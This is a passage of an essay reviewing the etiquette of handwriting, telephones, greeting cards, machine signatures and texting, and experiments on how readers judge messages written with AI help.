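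When a reader asked about condolences by text or email, Miss Manners, in *Stamp of approval goes to handwritten condolences*, recommended handwriting because it is more formal and shows more effort. In 1890 nearly everyone wrote letters by hand, so handwriting showed no special effort. It began to do so once there was an easier way to write. The etiquette columnist Etiquetteer notes that people in business have even gone back to handwriting thank-you notes after job interviews, which they once would have typed. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, conclude from four other historical episodes that technology can stabilise a moral system as well as destabilise it. Something similar may have happened with handwriting, as easier methods gave people a new reason to keep it for the occasions they thought most serious.

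In business, the typewriter reduced the personal part of a letter to the signature, but courtesy still mattered. Thornborough wanted whoever wrote or dictated a letter to sign it in ink, and she disliked the line "Dictated but not read" because it made the reader feel unimportant. But she wrote that the head of a firm who had too many routine letters to sign should have a clerk with similar handwriting sign his name, and should never use a rubber stamp.

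Her reason was that the personal touch was good for business. A stamp would at least not have misled the customer, while the clerk's imitation led him to believe that the head of the firm had handled the letter personally. Thornborough kept the appearance of personal attention but gave up the attention itself and the sincerity. Anyone who copies out a chatbot's letter by hand is doing something similar.

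### Telephones

The rules about invitations changed faster. According to a 1906 *Los Angeles Herald* article reprinted in Graber (2016), the smartest hostesses were constantly inviting people by word of mouth or by telephone. They wanted small parties and preferred to keep them quiet. So an informal invitation, including one by telephone, could be a sign of high standing rather than of an inability to manage a proper note.

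Advice from 1911 in Click Americana's *Good form* accepts the telephone for social purposes but not for answering a written invitation, because a reply should take the same form as the invitation and because a hostess might never get a message that went through her maid. The second reason would disappear once people answered their own telephones, but the first is pure convention and could last as long as people cared about it. A longer version of the same advice, in Etiquipedia's *Etiquette and Invitations by Phone* (2025), adds that by telephone a hostess got her answer at once and no longer spent up to a week wondering who was coming.

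Etiquipedia's *Edwardian Phone Etiquette* (2021) quotes another writer of the period, who allowed telephoned invitations to all but strictly formal events if both parties were happy with them. When in doubt, the sender should use the "more respectful written form". Like Thornborough's rule about typing to friends, this advice let the recipient's preference decide what the sender owed while a custom was changing. This approach is sensible, but senders have to know or ask what the recipient would mind.

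For a while people also applied the manners of letters to the telephone. Edwardian Promenade's *Telephone Etiquette* describes rules under which a lady who had her servant ring another household had to let that servant deal with the other lady's servant. If she rang in person and a servant answered, she had to word her invitation as carefully as she would in a note.

By 1922, when Emily Post published the first edition of *Etiquette*, the argument about telephoning informal invitations was over. Post wrote that custom had removed all disgrace from the telephone, and that only a few "letter-loving hostesses" still wrote. Guests still had to answer a formal invitation by hand, or at least have a secretary do so, and filling in a printed reply form was vulgar. Yet Post had no complaint about printed forms that the hostess never saw. Large households kept a pad of printed slips in the pantry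 for telephoned invitations. A member of the family crossed out "accept" or "regret", and the butler read the answer over the telephone.

Two years later, Thornborough complained that many young people telephoned their answers to formal invitations because "writing is so much trouble". Her complaint is evidence that people were breaking even the rule about formal replies.

The duty to reply to informal invitations thus changed form within about twenty years. It may also have become more demanding, because a guest invited by telephone had to answer while the hostess waited, whereas a letter gave her several days to decide or find a tactful excuse. None of these writers mentions that burden, perhaps because they mostly took the hostess's side.

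Etiquette writers followed custom here more than they led it, while the telephone companies tried harder to lead. Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2023) describes a pledge AT&T promoted, in which users promised to be as courteous on the telephone as face to face, and a 1910 Bell essay contest whose winner attacked the "undignified" habit of saying "Hello". Between 1916 and 1919, according to *Early Telephone Etiquette*, the company's advertisements told customers to say who they were and not to talk with a cigar in their mouths. The companies couldn't stop people saying hello, but they had real power over the worst behaviour. They cut off abusive customers and got laws passed under which people could be jailed for swearing on the line.

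They also did not determine what people used the telephone for. *America Calling*, Fischer's study of its spread through three Californian communities, found that women were especially keen users, at first against the industry's wishes. Fischer (1990) argues that the early promoters, who had come from the telegraph business, expected people to use the telephone as they used telegrams, for short and necessary messages. But customers rang their friends to chat. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer recalls a later AT&T leader who told colleagues that they had been wrong to discourage this.

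Fischer credits consumers alone with making the telephone sociable, which may slightly overstate their role. Some companies saw early that they could sell the telephone for social use. Smithsonian Magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* quotes a 1911 Californian advertisement that promised to relieve the loneliness of farmers' wives. But customers had found this use before the companies advertised it.

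Telephone chats partly replaced informal calls, the short visits that women in particular had made to one another. If those visits were meant to keep up friendships, the telephone seems to have changed only how people did so. Fischer found that the telephone supported a wide range of relationships and relieved some of the boredom of rural life, and it spared women much of the work of visiting. A visitor gives more time and attention than someone who telephones, so a few people may have lost something they valued. But there is little sign that people stopped thinking they should keep in touch with their friends.

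### Printed cards

Unlike a typed letter or a telephone call, a greeting card did not contain the sender's own words, and people have long complained about that. *Understanding Authenticity in Commercial Sentiment* (West, 2018) opens with a speaker who calls cards "very insincere" and compares them to prostitutes. *A Token of My Affection* (Shank) describes how the greeting card business grew out of ordinary printing and stationery firms in the mid-nineteenth century. It now earns billions of dollars.

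Shank thinks feelings can be sincere even when the words are borrowed. In Ohio State News' *Valentine Cards May Be Cliched and Stereotypical, But They Show True Feelings*, he says that modern cards play on the joke of "buying someone else's words to say something deeply personal". He thinks irony and cliché both put some distance between the sender and the emotion, which can make it easier to express. This works because the recipient knows that a stranger wrote the verse, just as the landlord who receives an angry letter knows that "Yours sincerely" is a conventional closing.

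Thornborough approved of cards and suggested keeping a supply in one's desk for emergencies, but she said a card should be sent in addition to a letter the sender owed, never in place of it. She also advised against sending a card if it would disappoint someone who was expecting a letter. By this test, a card that pleased a distant cousin could slight a close friend, so the sender had to know what each expected.

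Post drew a similar boundary in a newspaper column, *Write Note of Thanks to Sympathetic Friends*. A daughter wanted to send printed thanks for slighter expressions of sympathy after a death, but her mother thought everyone should get a note. Post answered that one card could acknowledge another, but a present or a letter of condolence required a written reply. She had gone further in *Etiquette*, where she called it rude for a private person to send a friend an engraved card of thanks. She made an exception for public officials with hundreds of strangers to thank, but said their cards should be signed in ink.

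These rules mostly kept people from sending cards when they already owed a letter. People sent cards on other occasions, many of which had previously required nothing. Cards also created some small new duties. Thornborough mentions a card for thanking someone who had sent you a card when you had forgotten to send them one. Manufacturers came up with the occasions, customers chose among them, and etiquette writers tried to say when a card was not enough.

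It is harder to trace how a signature or an added line came to count as the personal part. Thornborough wanted people to sign cards with their full names, but only because she had received cards from "Mary" and knew at least six Marys who were travelling at the time. The ink signature on an official's card is a closer example, because it showed the recipient that he had handled that particular card, though he had plainly not composed it for her.

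An added line can also mislead. Letitia Baldrige, who worked for Jackie Kennedy, admitted in a memoir that she had written chatty letters to Kennedy's aunts, which Kennedy signed after adding a handwritten postscript. Etiquetteer, who retells the story, forgives this because the aunts might otherwise never have heard from her. Anyone can tell which words on a greeting card are the sender's own, but Kennedy's postscript made the rest of the letter look like hers too. A personal sentence added to an AI draft could mislead in the same way, unless the reader knows about the draft.

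Printed cards don't seem to have ended letter-writing. Thornborough believed it was in decline, but she blamed laziness, tennis, motoring and the cinema, and said little against cards. Contemporaries disagreed about whether a decline would be a loss. *How to Write Letters*, a manual from the same period, dismisses the old letter of ceremony as no more useful "than a powdered wig". If fewer people were writing letters in the 1920s, it is difficult to say how much any one invention contributed.

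### Signing machines

In 2004 some colonels at the Pentagon suspected that Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, was using a machine to sign letters to the families of soldiers killed in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Garden Island, a Hawaiian newspaper, reported that they told David Hackworth, a decorated soldier turned journalist. The Pentagon denied the story, then admitted it in December. Rumsfeld said he had written and approved more than 1,000 letters but had not signed each one, because he wanted families to hear quickly. Outside the Beltway's *Rumsfeld to Personally Sign Condolence Letters* reproduces his statement, in which he promised to sign every letter in future.

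Politicians from both parties criticized Rumsfeld for having a machine sign condolence letters. Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator, said that some personal attention was "the least that we could expect" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Rumsfeld to sign condolence letters*). Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, called it a failure of leadership (9News, *Rumsfeld criticized for having machine sign condolence letters*). A columnist thought it an insult that the man who had sent these soldiers to war hadn't found time to write his name (Lawrence Journal-World, *Real signature a necessary act of respect*).

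At ten seconds each, the secretary could have signed 1,000 letters by hand in under three hours, spread over three years of war. That is too little effort to be the main reason the families valued the signature. More likely, they valued it because it implied that he had looked at the name of one dead soldier for a few seconds. A person can approve a stack of letters without looking at any of the names, but signing them by hand, even without thinking, means taking them one at a time.

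Rumsfeld said the words in his letters were his own but had a machine sign them, whereas the colleague himself signed a message that ChatGPT had written. Both caused outrage or disappointment, which suggests that writing the words or signing them is not enough when the recipient expects the sender to do both. It also matters that the recipients found out afterwards. If the Pentagon's letters had carried an openly printed signature from the start, families might have thought them cold, but they would have had no reason to feel tricked.

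The dispute also cast doubt on signatures that may have been real. Ted Smith, whose son Eric had died in Iraq, told Hackworth that the president's letter to him had a thick green signature, which he had always believed was a stamp. Salon (2004) reported that a White House spokesman replied that the president signed all such letters himself. If that was true, the president had met his obligation to Smith, but Smith got no comfort from it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect AI to spread this kind of doubt about sincere messages.

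Some military families didn't care either way. The father of a serving Marine wrote, in HMM-364's *A Marine's Father Speaks*, that a condolence letter from the defense secretary was "not even worth opening", because the secretary didn't know his son. Families wanted to hear from the men who had served with their son. The father had not lost his own son, so he was guessing at how he would feel. But he may have been right that a politician's letter, whether signed by a person or a machine, is a poor substitute for one from someone who knew the dead man.

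The critics appealed to a duty they thought Rumsfeld already had, and he accepted it within days, so the norm neither eroded nor changed form. Nobody in the dispute argued that a machine signature should now count as a signature, and Rumsfeld defended the machine only as a way to save time. He had used it in secret, so the public had no chance to get used to it. The case shows how quickly people can enforce an old norm once they discover a breach, but it gives little indication of how many breaches go undiscovered.

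### How far to trust the etiquette books

The households Post described in her early work had a butler and a pantry. By 1937, when her book had sold almost 500,000 copies, she was preparing an edition with allowances for people who had no servants, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Queen of Etiquette Lets Her Hair Down, Sort Of* (2019). Thornborough wrote for people lower down the social scale, but still for those she called well-bred. Nearly all of this evidence is American. Farm families in 1910 probably had firm views about what neighbours owed one another after a death, but the manuals largely omit them.

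Etiquette writers also had a reason to make rules sound settled, since readers were paying to be told what was correct. Thornborough told readers to write notes inviting friends to a wedding rather than send printed invitations, but she was unusually frank in conceding that the only reason was custom, which she thought was enough. Complaints are often more informative than rules. Few writers forbid what nobody does, so when one insists that guests must not telephone, some guests almost certainly were telephoning.

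The surviving anecdotes are a skewed sample too. People repeat the story of the backwoodsman because it is funny. Pessimists Archive collects old alarms about new technology, which are most entertaining when they proved groundless. Graber, who reprinted the letters to Landers and Van Buren, has arthritis and approves of typing. Anyone who reads only such collections will think that objections to a new device are always silly and eventually fade. Objections that proved right are less entertaining to read, and a custom that vanished without complaint may have left no anecdotes.

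Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that typewriters, telephones and printed cards cannot compose a message for a particular reader. A typewriter reproduces the sender's own sentences, a telephone carries the sender's voice, and a card gives thousands of people the same verse. The nearest thing in print was the book of model letters. Thornborough remembered laughing at one that included a proposal from a widower to a young girl and another for a man who had not yet met the woman. Post told readers to say only what they truly felt in a letter of condolence, then supplied some sample notes for those who didn't know what to write. But a model letter contained nothing about the person who had died, so a daughter who received a letter mentioning her father's years at the office could be fairly sure that the writer had given him some thought.

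Some people had somebody else compose letters for a particular reader, like the ones Baldrige wrote to Kennedy's aunts, but this was probably rare enough that most people never had to decide what they thought of it.

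## What field studies show about phones, texting and the duty to reply

Etiquette writers could complain that people had stopped answering letters, but they had no counts of replies. Since the 1970s researchers have counted replies, filmed friends at lunch with their phones out, and asked thousands of people what they think of such behaviour. Researchers can't tell from counts alone whether people who leave a card unanswered still think they should answer it, or think that particular card needed no answer. To find out, they would have to record both what people do and what they blame each other for, and repeat this some years later.

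### Christmas cards from strangers

For *Season's Greetings* (1976), the sociologists Phillip Kunz and Michael Woolcott sent Christmas cards to 578 strangers. According to Scientific American's *I’ll Show You My Holiday Card If You Show Me Yours*, 117 (20%) replied, some with photographs of their children or several pages about their lives. Kunz and Woolcott mainly wanted to know what made people more likely to respond. Expensive cards brought replies from 30% of recipients and plain ones from 15%. Cards from "Dr. and Mrs. Kunz" had a 26% reply rate, compared with 15% for cards from "Phil and Joyce".

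Popular retellings give a higher reply rate. In GBH's *Give and Take* (2012), Kunz remembers choosing about 600 names, and The Society Pages reports some 200 replies, which would be a third. Scientific American's figures are probably more reliable because it cites the original paper. According to The Society Pages, Kunz's address stayed on other people's Christmas lists for nearly 15 years. One unexplained card was apparently enough to start a small convention of the kind Lewis described, between people who had no other reason to write to each other.

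Meier (2016), in *Bah Humbug*, tried something similar with 755 people, and only 2% (about 15) replied. He wanted to test whether people respond more readily to a stranger who resembles them, but got too few replies to compare.

The gloomiest explanation is that people no longer feel they should return a kindness. If so, the change must have been fairly sudden. Discover's *Only 2% of People Will Return A Christmas Card From A Stranger* reports that Kunz repeated his experiment in 2000 and again got a 20% response rate. Either something changed after that, or Meier's cards were less appealing than Kunz's. Card quality made a large difference in 1976, but even the plain cards got a far higher response rate than Meier's.

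Fear of fraud has more evidence behind it. Twelve of Meier's recipients wrote to him afterwards. Most were friendly, but three were troubled that a stranger had their address. He then asked 494 other people how likely they would be to return such a card. Those who found it more suspicious or threatening said they were less likely to return it, as did those who used email more. But the card was imaginary, and people who don't want to reply may call a card suspicious partly for that reason.

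Still, some of Kunz's recipients in 1976 seem to have assumed that they had forgotten a friend, whereas some of Meier's wondered what a stranger wanted. Six of Kunz's recipients wrote to ask how they knew him, and a Chicago family who happened to be called Kunz complained to the police about all the people contacting them to find out who Phil and Joyce were.

A third possibility is that people send fewer cards in general. A household that posts sixty every December has spares and can easily answer one more card, while a household that sends none would have to buy one. In the Scientific American article, the writer found her leftovers useful when late cards arrived from people who weren't on her list. This explanation would fit Meier's finding about email, but testing it would require knowing how many cards each household sent.

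If suspicion is the main explanation, replies fell by nine tenths without any change in what people think they owe a friend. Someone who throws away an apparent marketing trick isn't breaking the rule about answering cards, because nobody thinks the rule covers marketing. AI could make this worse. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect it to cast doubt on sincere messages, and that doubt would also give people a reason to leave a real friend's letter unanswered. Researchers could better test whether the duty itself has weakened by studying cards from people the recipients know and asking those who didn't reply whether they felt bad about it.

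### Phones at the table

Phones have also made it easier for the duty to reply to conflict with the duty to be attentive to the people present. If Nadia answers her sister's text during dinner with Tom, she takes some of her attention away from him. This seems to be common. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views on Mobile Etiquette* (2015) describes a survey of 3,217 American adults in May and June 2014. Among smartphone owners, 73% had read a text, email or other message during their most recent social gathering.

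Of all mobile phone owners, 89% had used their phone in some way at that gathering. Yet 82% of adults said phone use at gatherings hurts the conversation at least occasionally. This looks like Southwood and Eriksson's imaginary Moldova, where nearly everyone breaks a rule about swimming pools that nearly everyone accepts.

The details weaken the resemblance. The 89% includes people who took a photograph or received a call. When Pew Research Center asked users for their reasons, 78% gave at least one that involved the group, such as sharing a picture of it or looking up something of interest. Only 30% gave a reason such as boredom or wanting to avoid the discussion, so roughly a quarter of phone owners had used their phones to withdraw from the group. Three quarters of owners also said that their own phone use distracted them from the group little or not at all. They may have underestimated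 the distraction, but if they believed their answers, they thought they were following the rule, unlike the Moldovans, who know they are breaking theirs.

Pew's questions about where phone use is acceptable come closer to measuring a social norm than questions about whether it hurts conversation, since people can think something hurts a conversation without thinking it wrong. About three quarters of adults accepted phone use on the street, 38% in restaurants and 5% in meetings, and *Smartphone growth creating etiquette challenges* (2015) reports that 88% thought it inappropriate at a family dinner. But the question about people's own conduct covered gatherings of any sort, so we can't tell how many of that 88% had their phones out at dinner.

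Younger people were more relaxed about using phones in company. Among phone owners under 30, 98% had used their phone at their latest gathering, compared with 69% of those aged 65 or over. People over 50 were more likely than younger people to say that phones frequently hurt a gathering (45% to 29%). Still, all age groups broadly agreed on where people should limit their phone use. The norm may fade as one generation replaces another, or people may become stricter as they age, but a single survey from 2014 can't show which.

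Chotpitayasunondh and Douglas (2016), in *How “phubbing” becomes the norm*, studied how people come to see phubbing as normal. Phubbing, or "phone snubbing", means ignoring someone you are with to look at your phone. They surveyed 251 people online, mostly young, recruited from among students, paid online workers and their own contacts. People who phubbed more, or whose companions phubbed them more, were somewhat more likely to see phubbing as the norm.

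Their score for "the norm" combined three questions about how familiar, recognised and typical phubbing was with two about whether the respondent and other people considered it appropriate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was about 3.7 to the first three and 2.0 to the other two, so respondents generally saw phubbing as common but inappropriate.

The published figures also show how loosely the two were related. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus twice their covariance. The standard deviation was 2.36 for the questions about familiarity, 1.38 for those about appropriateness and 2.94 for the total, so:

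covariance = (2.94² − 2.36² − 1.38²) / 2 ≈ 0.58

correlation = 0.58 / (2.36 × 1.38) ≈ 0.18

A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who thought phubbing was common were apparently not much more likely to think it was acceptable, although the correlation may be a little low because two questions make a rough measure. The main result may therefore mean only that people who live among phubbers have noticed them.

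It is also hard to tell what causes what, since people who already think phubbing is normal may do it more. One-off surveys can be misleading about this. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a review of research on online communication, gives an example in which people who communicated more with someone online also saw and phoned that person more. But when the researchers followed the same people over time, greater internet use went with fewer visits.

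Chotpitayasunondh and Douglas suggest that phubbing spreads partly because people do it back to those who do it to them. If Tom picks up his phone, Nadia might pick up hers because she assumes he won't mind, in which case the norm against phubbing is weakening between them. Or she might do it to retaliate, which means she still thinks he was rude. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases.

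Among the studies of cards and phones, only these two surveys asked about both conduct and approval, so only they help much in distinguishing a practice that has spread from a duty that people have stopped recognising. They suggest that phone use had spread well beyond what people approved of. But each survey was carried out only once, so neither can show whether approval was rising. The card experiments cover three dates but include no question about blame. If a similar group answered the two questions about appropriateness today and the average had risen from 2 to 4, that would be good evidence that the norm had weakened.

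### What inattention does to people

Even then, friends might owe each other their attention if being ignored is bad for them whatever the custom. Dwyer, Kushlev and Dunn, in *Smartphone use undermines enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions*, tested whether phones spoil a meal. They invited 304 people to a café in Vancouver in groups of three to five friends or relatives. Half of the participants, assigned at random by group, kept their phones on the table with the ringer or vibration on, supposedly so that they could answer a survey question by text. The others got the question on paper and put their phones away in a container. Judging by video of the meals, people with phones on the table spent 11% of the time using them, compared with 1% for the others.

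Diners with phones rated their enjoyment at 4.98 out of 7, compared with 5.36 for those without. The diners with phones also felt more distracted and, to the researchers' surprise, slightly more bored. The average difference across all outcomes was small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups felt almost equally close to their companions (5.78 and 5.82).

In a second study, 123 American students answered short surveys five times a day for a week, covering 1,244 occasions when they had been with other people. When they had used their phones, they enjoyed those occasions less (4.78 versus 5.33) and felt less connected. This time the students chose whether to use their phones, so dull company might explain both the phone use and the lower enjoyment.

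These students belonged to a generation that grew up with mobile phones, yet phones still distracted them. This fits the earlier point that a group can change what counts as rude more easily than whether people listen. But the loss in the café was small enough that friends might reasonably accept it in exchange for being reachable. Dwyer and colleagues also say that other experiments on the presence of phones had used small samples and produced mixed results.

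The café experiment can't show that diners wronged each other. Everyone at a table was in the same condition, so it is unclear whether diners suffered from their own phones or from their companions' phones, and only the latter would give them a complaint against someone else. They also had little reason to blame each other, because the experimenters had told them to keep their phones out.

### One-click replies

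Online, people can acknowledge a friend's news with a click instead of a written reply. Burke and Kraut (2016), in *The Relationship Between Facebook Use and Well-Being Depends on Communication Type*, compared the two. They recruited 1,910 Facebook users through advertisements, surveyed them monthly for three months and matched their answers with counts of their activity on the site. According to Pacific Standard's *How Friends Make Us Happy on Facebook*, they counted posts, comments and messages as "composed" communication, and likes and pokes as "one-click".

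Users who received more composed messages from close friends tended to become happier and less lonely, but those who received more likes did not. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Growing Closer on Facebook* (Burke and Kraut, 2014), studied 3,649 users and 26,134 of their friends. It found that composed messages were associated with larger increases in closeness than likes were, even after accounting for contact in person, by phone and by email.

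According to *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, getting about 60 more comments from close friends was associated with as large a rise in perceived support as people report after a death in the family, when they receive many condolences. A single comment presumably has very little effect.

The study followed people over time, which is better than surveying them once, and users' initial well-being didn't predict how much their friends later wrote to them. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to receive comments, so someone who had just moved house or lost a job may have received more messages and also felt different for reasons other than the messages. Burke also worked for Facebook, which had an interest in the answer.

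In the university press release *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better* (Spice, 2016), Burke says that a sentence or two can be enough and that what matters is that a close friend "takes the time to personalize it". This goes beyond the data, because the researchers counted the comments without reading them. They knew only that a friend had typed something instead of clicking. At the time, typing was fairly good evidence that the friend had chosen the words. Now that phones and email programs offer AI-written replies, a message that looks composed may have taken one click. The recipients may have benefited from the words, from the friend's time or from believing that the friend had spent it. If AI wrote the comments, only the benefit from the words would be secure.

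Burke and Kraut didn't ask people whether a friend *owed* them a comment. People may well accept a like as enough for a holiday photograph and still expect more when somebody dies. If a like came to count as condolence too, the duty would have changed form, but these results give some reason to doubt that a like would comfort people as well as the old form did.

### The full stop

Texting has also given people new ways to sound sincere or insincere. In *Texting insincerely*, Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues (2016) asked students to read short exchanges that ended in replies such as "Okay" and "Sure", with or without a full stop. Students rated the replies with a full stop as less sincere when the exchanges looked like text messages, but the full stop made no difference when similar exchanges appeared as handwritten notes.

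As a control, the handwritten notes rule out the idea that full stops seem cold in all writing. Readers had learned a rule that applied only to texts. A plausible explanation is that the end of a short text already shows where the sentence ends, so a full stop is optional and readers look for a reason the sender included it. Handwriting gained extra meaning in a similar way once people could type instead.

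The sample was narrow: 126 undergraduates (Feeney, 2015), who read invented conversations rather than texting anyone. The experiment measured only how readers interpret a full stop. For a convention in Lewis's sense, senders would also have to leave it out because they expect readers to interpret it that way. The experiment doesn't show how the rule arose either, but the rule must be fairly new because texting is.

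*Text messages that end in a period seen as less sincere* (2015) describes follow-up work in which the same team found that an exclamation mark made a reply seem more sincere. An exclamation mark is no harder to type for someone who is indifferent, but signals that take no effort can still be informative when nobody gains much by lying. A friend who agrees to lunch on Thursday rarely has a reason to fake enthusiasm, whereas an old colleague writing to a grieving daughter may have a reason to fake sympathy. If people began adding exclamation marks to everything out of politeness, readers would stop taking them as a sign of sincerity, as they have with "Yours sincerely".

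Texters still have a duty to be sincere, but the signs of sincerity have changed. A grandmother who learned to punctuate every sentence may not know that her grandson will read "Sure." as annoyed, and he should probably make allowances for her. Whether people do so is an open question in this research. Celia Klin, who led the research, told Binghamton University that future work might look at how the relationship between two texters affects what they read into punctuation.

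## Experiments on messages written with AI

The full-stop experiment changed the text message itself, and one added character made it seem less sincere. Most experiments on AI-written messages keep the message the same and change only what readers know about it. Everyone reads the same apology or thank-you email, but researchers tell a random group of readers that AI helped write it. All the readers then rate the sender's warmth, sincerity or trustworthiness. Since the words are identical, any difference beyond chance must come from what readers believe about how the sender produced them.

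In several recent studies, AI wrote every message, including those that readers believed the sender had written. The ratings therefore don't show whether people would prefer the clumsier letter the sender would have written alone. But they fit the case of the daughter, who liked the colleague's letter until she learned it was written with AI.

In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) found that people mistrusted Airbnb hosts if they thought AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that readers thought less warmly of people who sent condolences or invitations with AI's help.

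Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied live conversations. According to Popular Science's *Sounding like an AI chatbot may hurt your credibility*, 219 pairs of people discussed policy by chat, and some could send "smart replies" with a click. Smart replies made up about one message in seven. They made the conversations more efficient and positive, and improved participants' opinions of each other. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies often judged that partner more harshly. The researchers didn't randomly assign suspicion, so some people may have disliked their partner before they suspected them of using smart replies.

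### Thanks, apologies and blame

Labeling a message as written with AI could lower a reader's opinion of the sender in two ways. The reader might take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold and calculating, or might think the message now reveals less about the sender. Either would make the sender of a thank-you note seem less warm. The effects should differ for an unkind message, because if AI help only weakens the evidence about the sender, it should make the sender seem less cold.

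*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) used this difference in two studies with 399 Americans in total. In the first, 119 people imagined that they had planned a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John and that other members of their group had harshly criticised the plan. John then sent a message that either apologised for his bad suggestions or blamed the participant for theirs. Half of the participants also saw a note under the message saying that AI had helped write parts of it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be.

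From these answers the researchers calculated a "signal-validity score":

score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

Suppose a reader rates a warm person's likelihood of sending John's apology at 8 and a cold person's at 2. The score is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8, so the apology is good evidence that John is warm. If she rates both at 5, the score is 0.5 and the apology is not evidence either way. This is Bayes' rule for a reader who starts out thinking John is equally likely to be warm or cold, as in the example of the condolence letters, although a rating from 1 to 9 is only a rough substitute for a probability.

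The second study had 280 participants and added messages in which John thanked the participant or bragged. This time participants rated John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

| Message and measure | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, signal-validity score | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Blame, signal-validity score | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Apology, warmth | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks, warmth | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame, warmth | 4.08 | 4.22 |
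| Bragging, warmth | 4.08 | 4.31 |

With the label, the apology scored 0.50, the point at which it gave no evidence about John's warmth. In the worked example, the daughter's letters reached the same point once AI made them equally easy for everyone. The label clearly hurt thanks and apologies. The evidence that it softens blame is much weaker, because the shift from 0.39 to 0.50 could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and so could the small rises in warmth for blame and bragging. The studies do establish that the label affects kind and unkind messages differently, so readers don't treat AI help as a general sign of bad character.

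Participants did rate John as less competent when his message carried the AI label, with his average falling from 4.70 to 4.09. Khadpe and colleagues also asked why he had used AI, and found 145 reasons in the answers. The most common, given 73 times, was that John needed help finding the words. Another 30 were that the subject was delicate, and 22 that he was short of time. Only 11 were that he was lazy, and 9 suggested that he didn't care about the other person.

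*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, December 2026) reports another study in which people doubted positive AI-written messages more than negative ones. We would expect this if readers think about motives, since people have more reason to fake affection than dislike.

In earlier work by Hohenstein and Jung, people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly if they knew AI was involved. If AI does soften blame, senders could take advantage of it. For example, Nadia might let a chatbot write her complaint to Tom, who might then blame her less for its harshness than he should.

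### What readers assume when nobody tells them

Hardly anyone labels a message as written with AI, so Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, included readers who knew nothing about how the message was written. In November 2024 they gave 647 American adults an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for another job, or a colleague's feedback on a project.

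Some participants learned that Alex had written every word, and others that a chatbot had written the whole email. A third group learned that either was possible, and a fourth heard nothing about AI. All four groups rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score where 0 is average.

| What readers knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
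| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

Readers who weren't told who wrote the email thought as well of Alex as those who knew Alex had written it. The possibility that AI wrote it seems not to have occurred to them. Readers who learned that either Alex or AI could have written it were a little more critical, but their opinions were still much closer to those of readers who knew Alex wrote it than to those of readers who knew AI did.

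Zhu and Molnar work out how much these readers suspected AI from a simple equation. If people don't know who wrote a message, their impression of the sender should be an average of the impressions they would form if they did know, weighted by how likely each possibility seems:

I(uncertain) = p(human) × I(human) + p(AI) × I(AI)

Putting in the impressions from the table and solving for the probability of AI gives:

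p(AI) = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Even readers who had just been thinking about chatbots behaved as if there were only about a one in five chance (19.4% from the unrounded data) that a chatbot wrote the email.

The equation also implies that if suspicion grew while the other two impressions stayed the same, every sender without a label would make the impression in the second column, whether or not they had used AI.

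| Suspicion of AI | Impression of the sender | Loss to someone who wrote unaided | Gain from hiding AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | −0.67 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

At the moment, people like the colleague benefit a lot from hiding their use of AI and do almost no harm to others. As readers become more suspicious, this secrecy benefits AI users less and does more harm to people who write their own letters.

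Readers may not average in this way. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend of using a chatbot may seem worse than being fooled, so people might give Alex the benefit of the doubt even if they think AI use quite likely. They may also prefer to think well of others. In either case, 19.4% would be lower than the likelihood of AI use they actually suspect.

Readers may also be less naive than the paper's title implies. In the same sample, 46% had used a chatbot within the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone, but the relevant figure for a reader is the share of messages, not of people. The average participant had sent such a message on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16% of them, and presumably wrote other messages unaided on the same days. Some had probably only corrected their grammar. A guess of one in five may therefore be about right, or even too high. Readers without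 information seem not to have considered AI at all, which is harder to defend.

Participants thought people they knew were less likely than other Americans to use AI for messages. On average, they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. If this is wishful thinking, it affects how people judge the messages they care about most.

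Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the results were the same. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's, which surprised Molnar.

### How suspicion spreads

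*The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity* (Cao and Li, October 2026) describes two experiments with mostly Chinese students. In the first, 546 people played an instructor who receives an apology from a student. In the second, 561 played a teacher who receives a thank-you letter. The message came with a clear hint that AI had been involved, a vague hint or no hint. According to *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026), an essay in Korean on AI-written apologies, participants found the message less sincere when there was a hint, and even less sincere when the hint was clear. The hints accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thank-you letter, which are sizeable effects for this kind of study.

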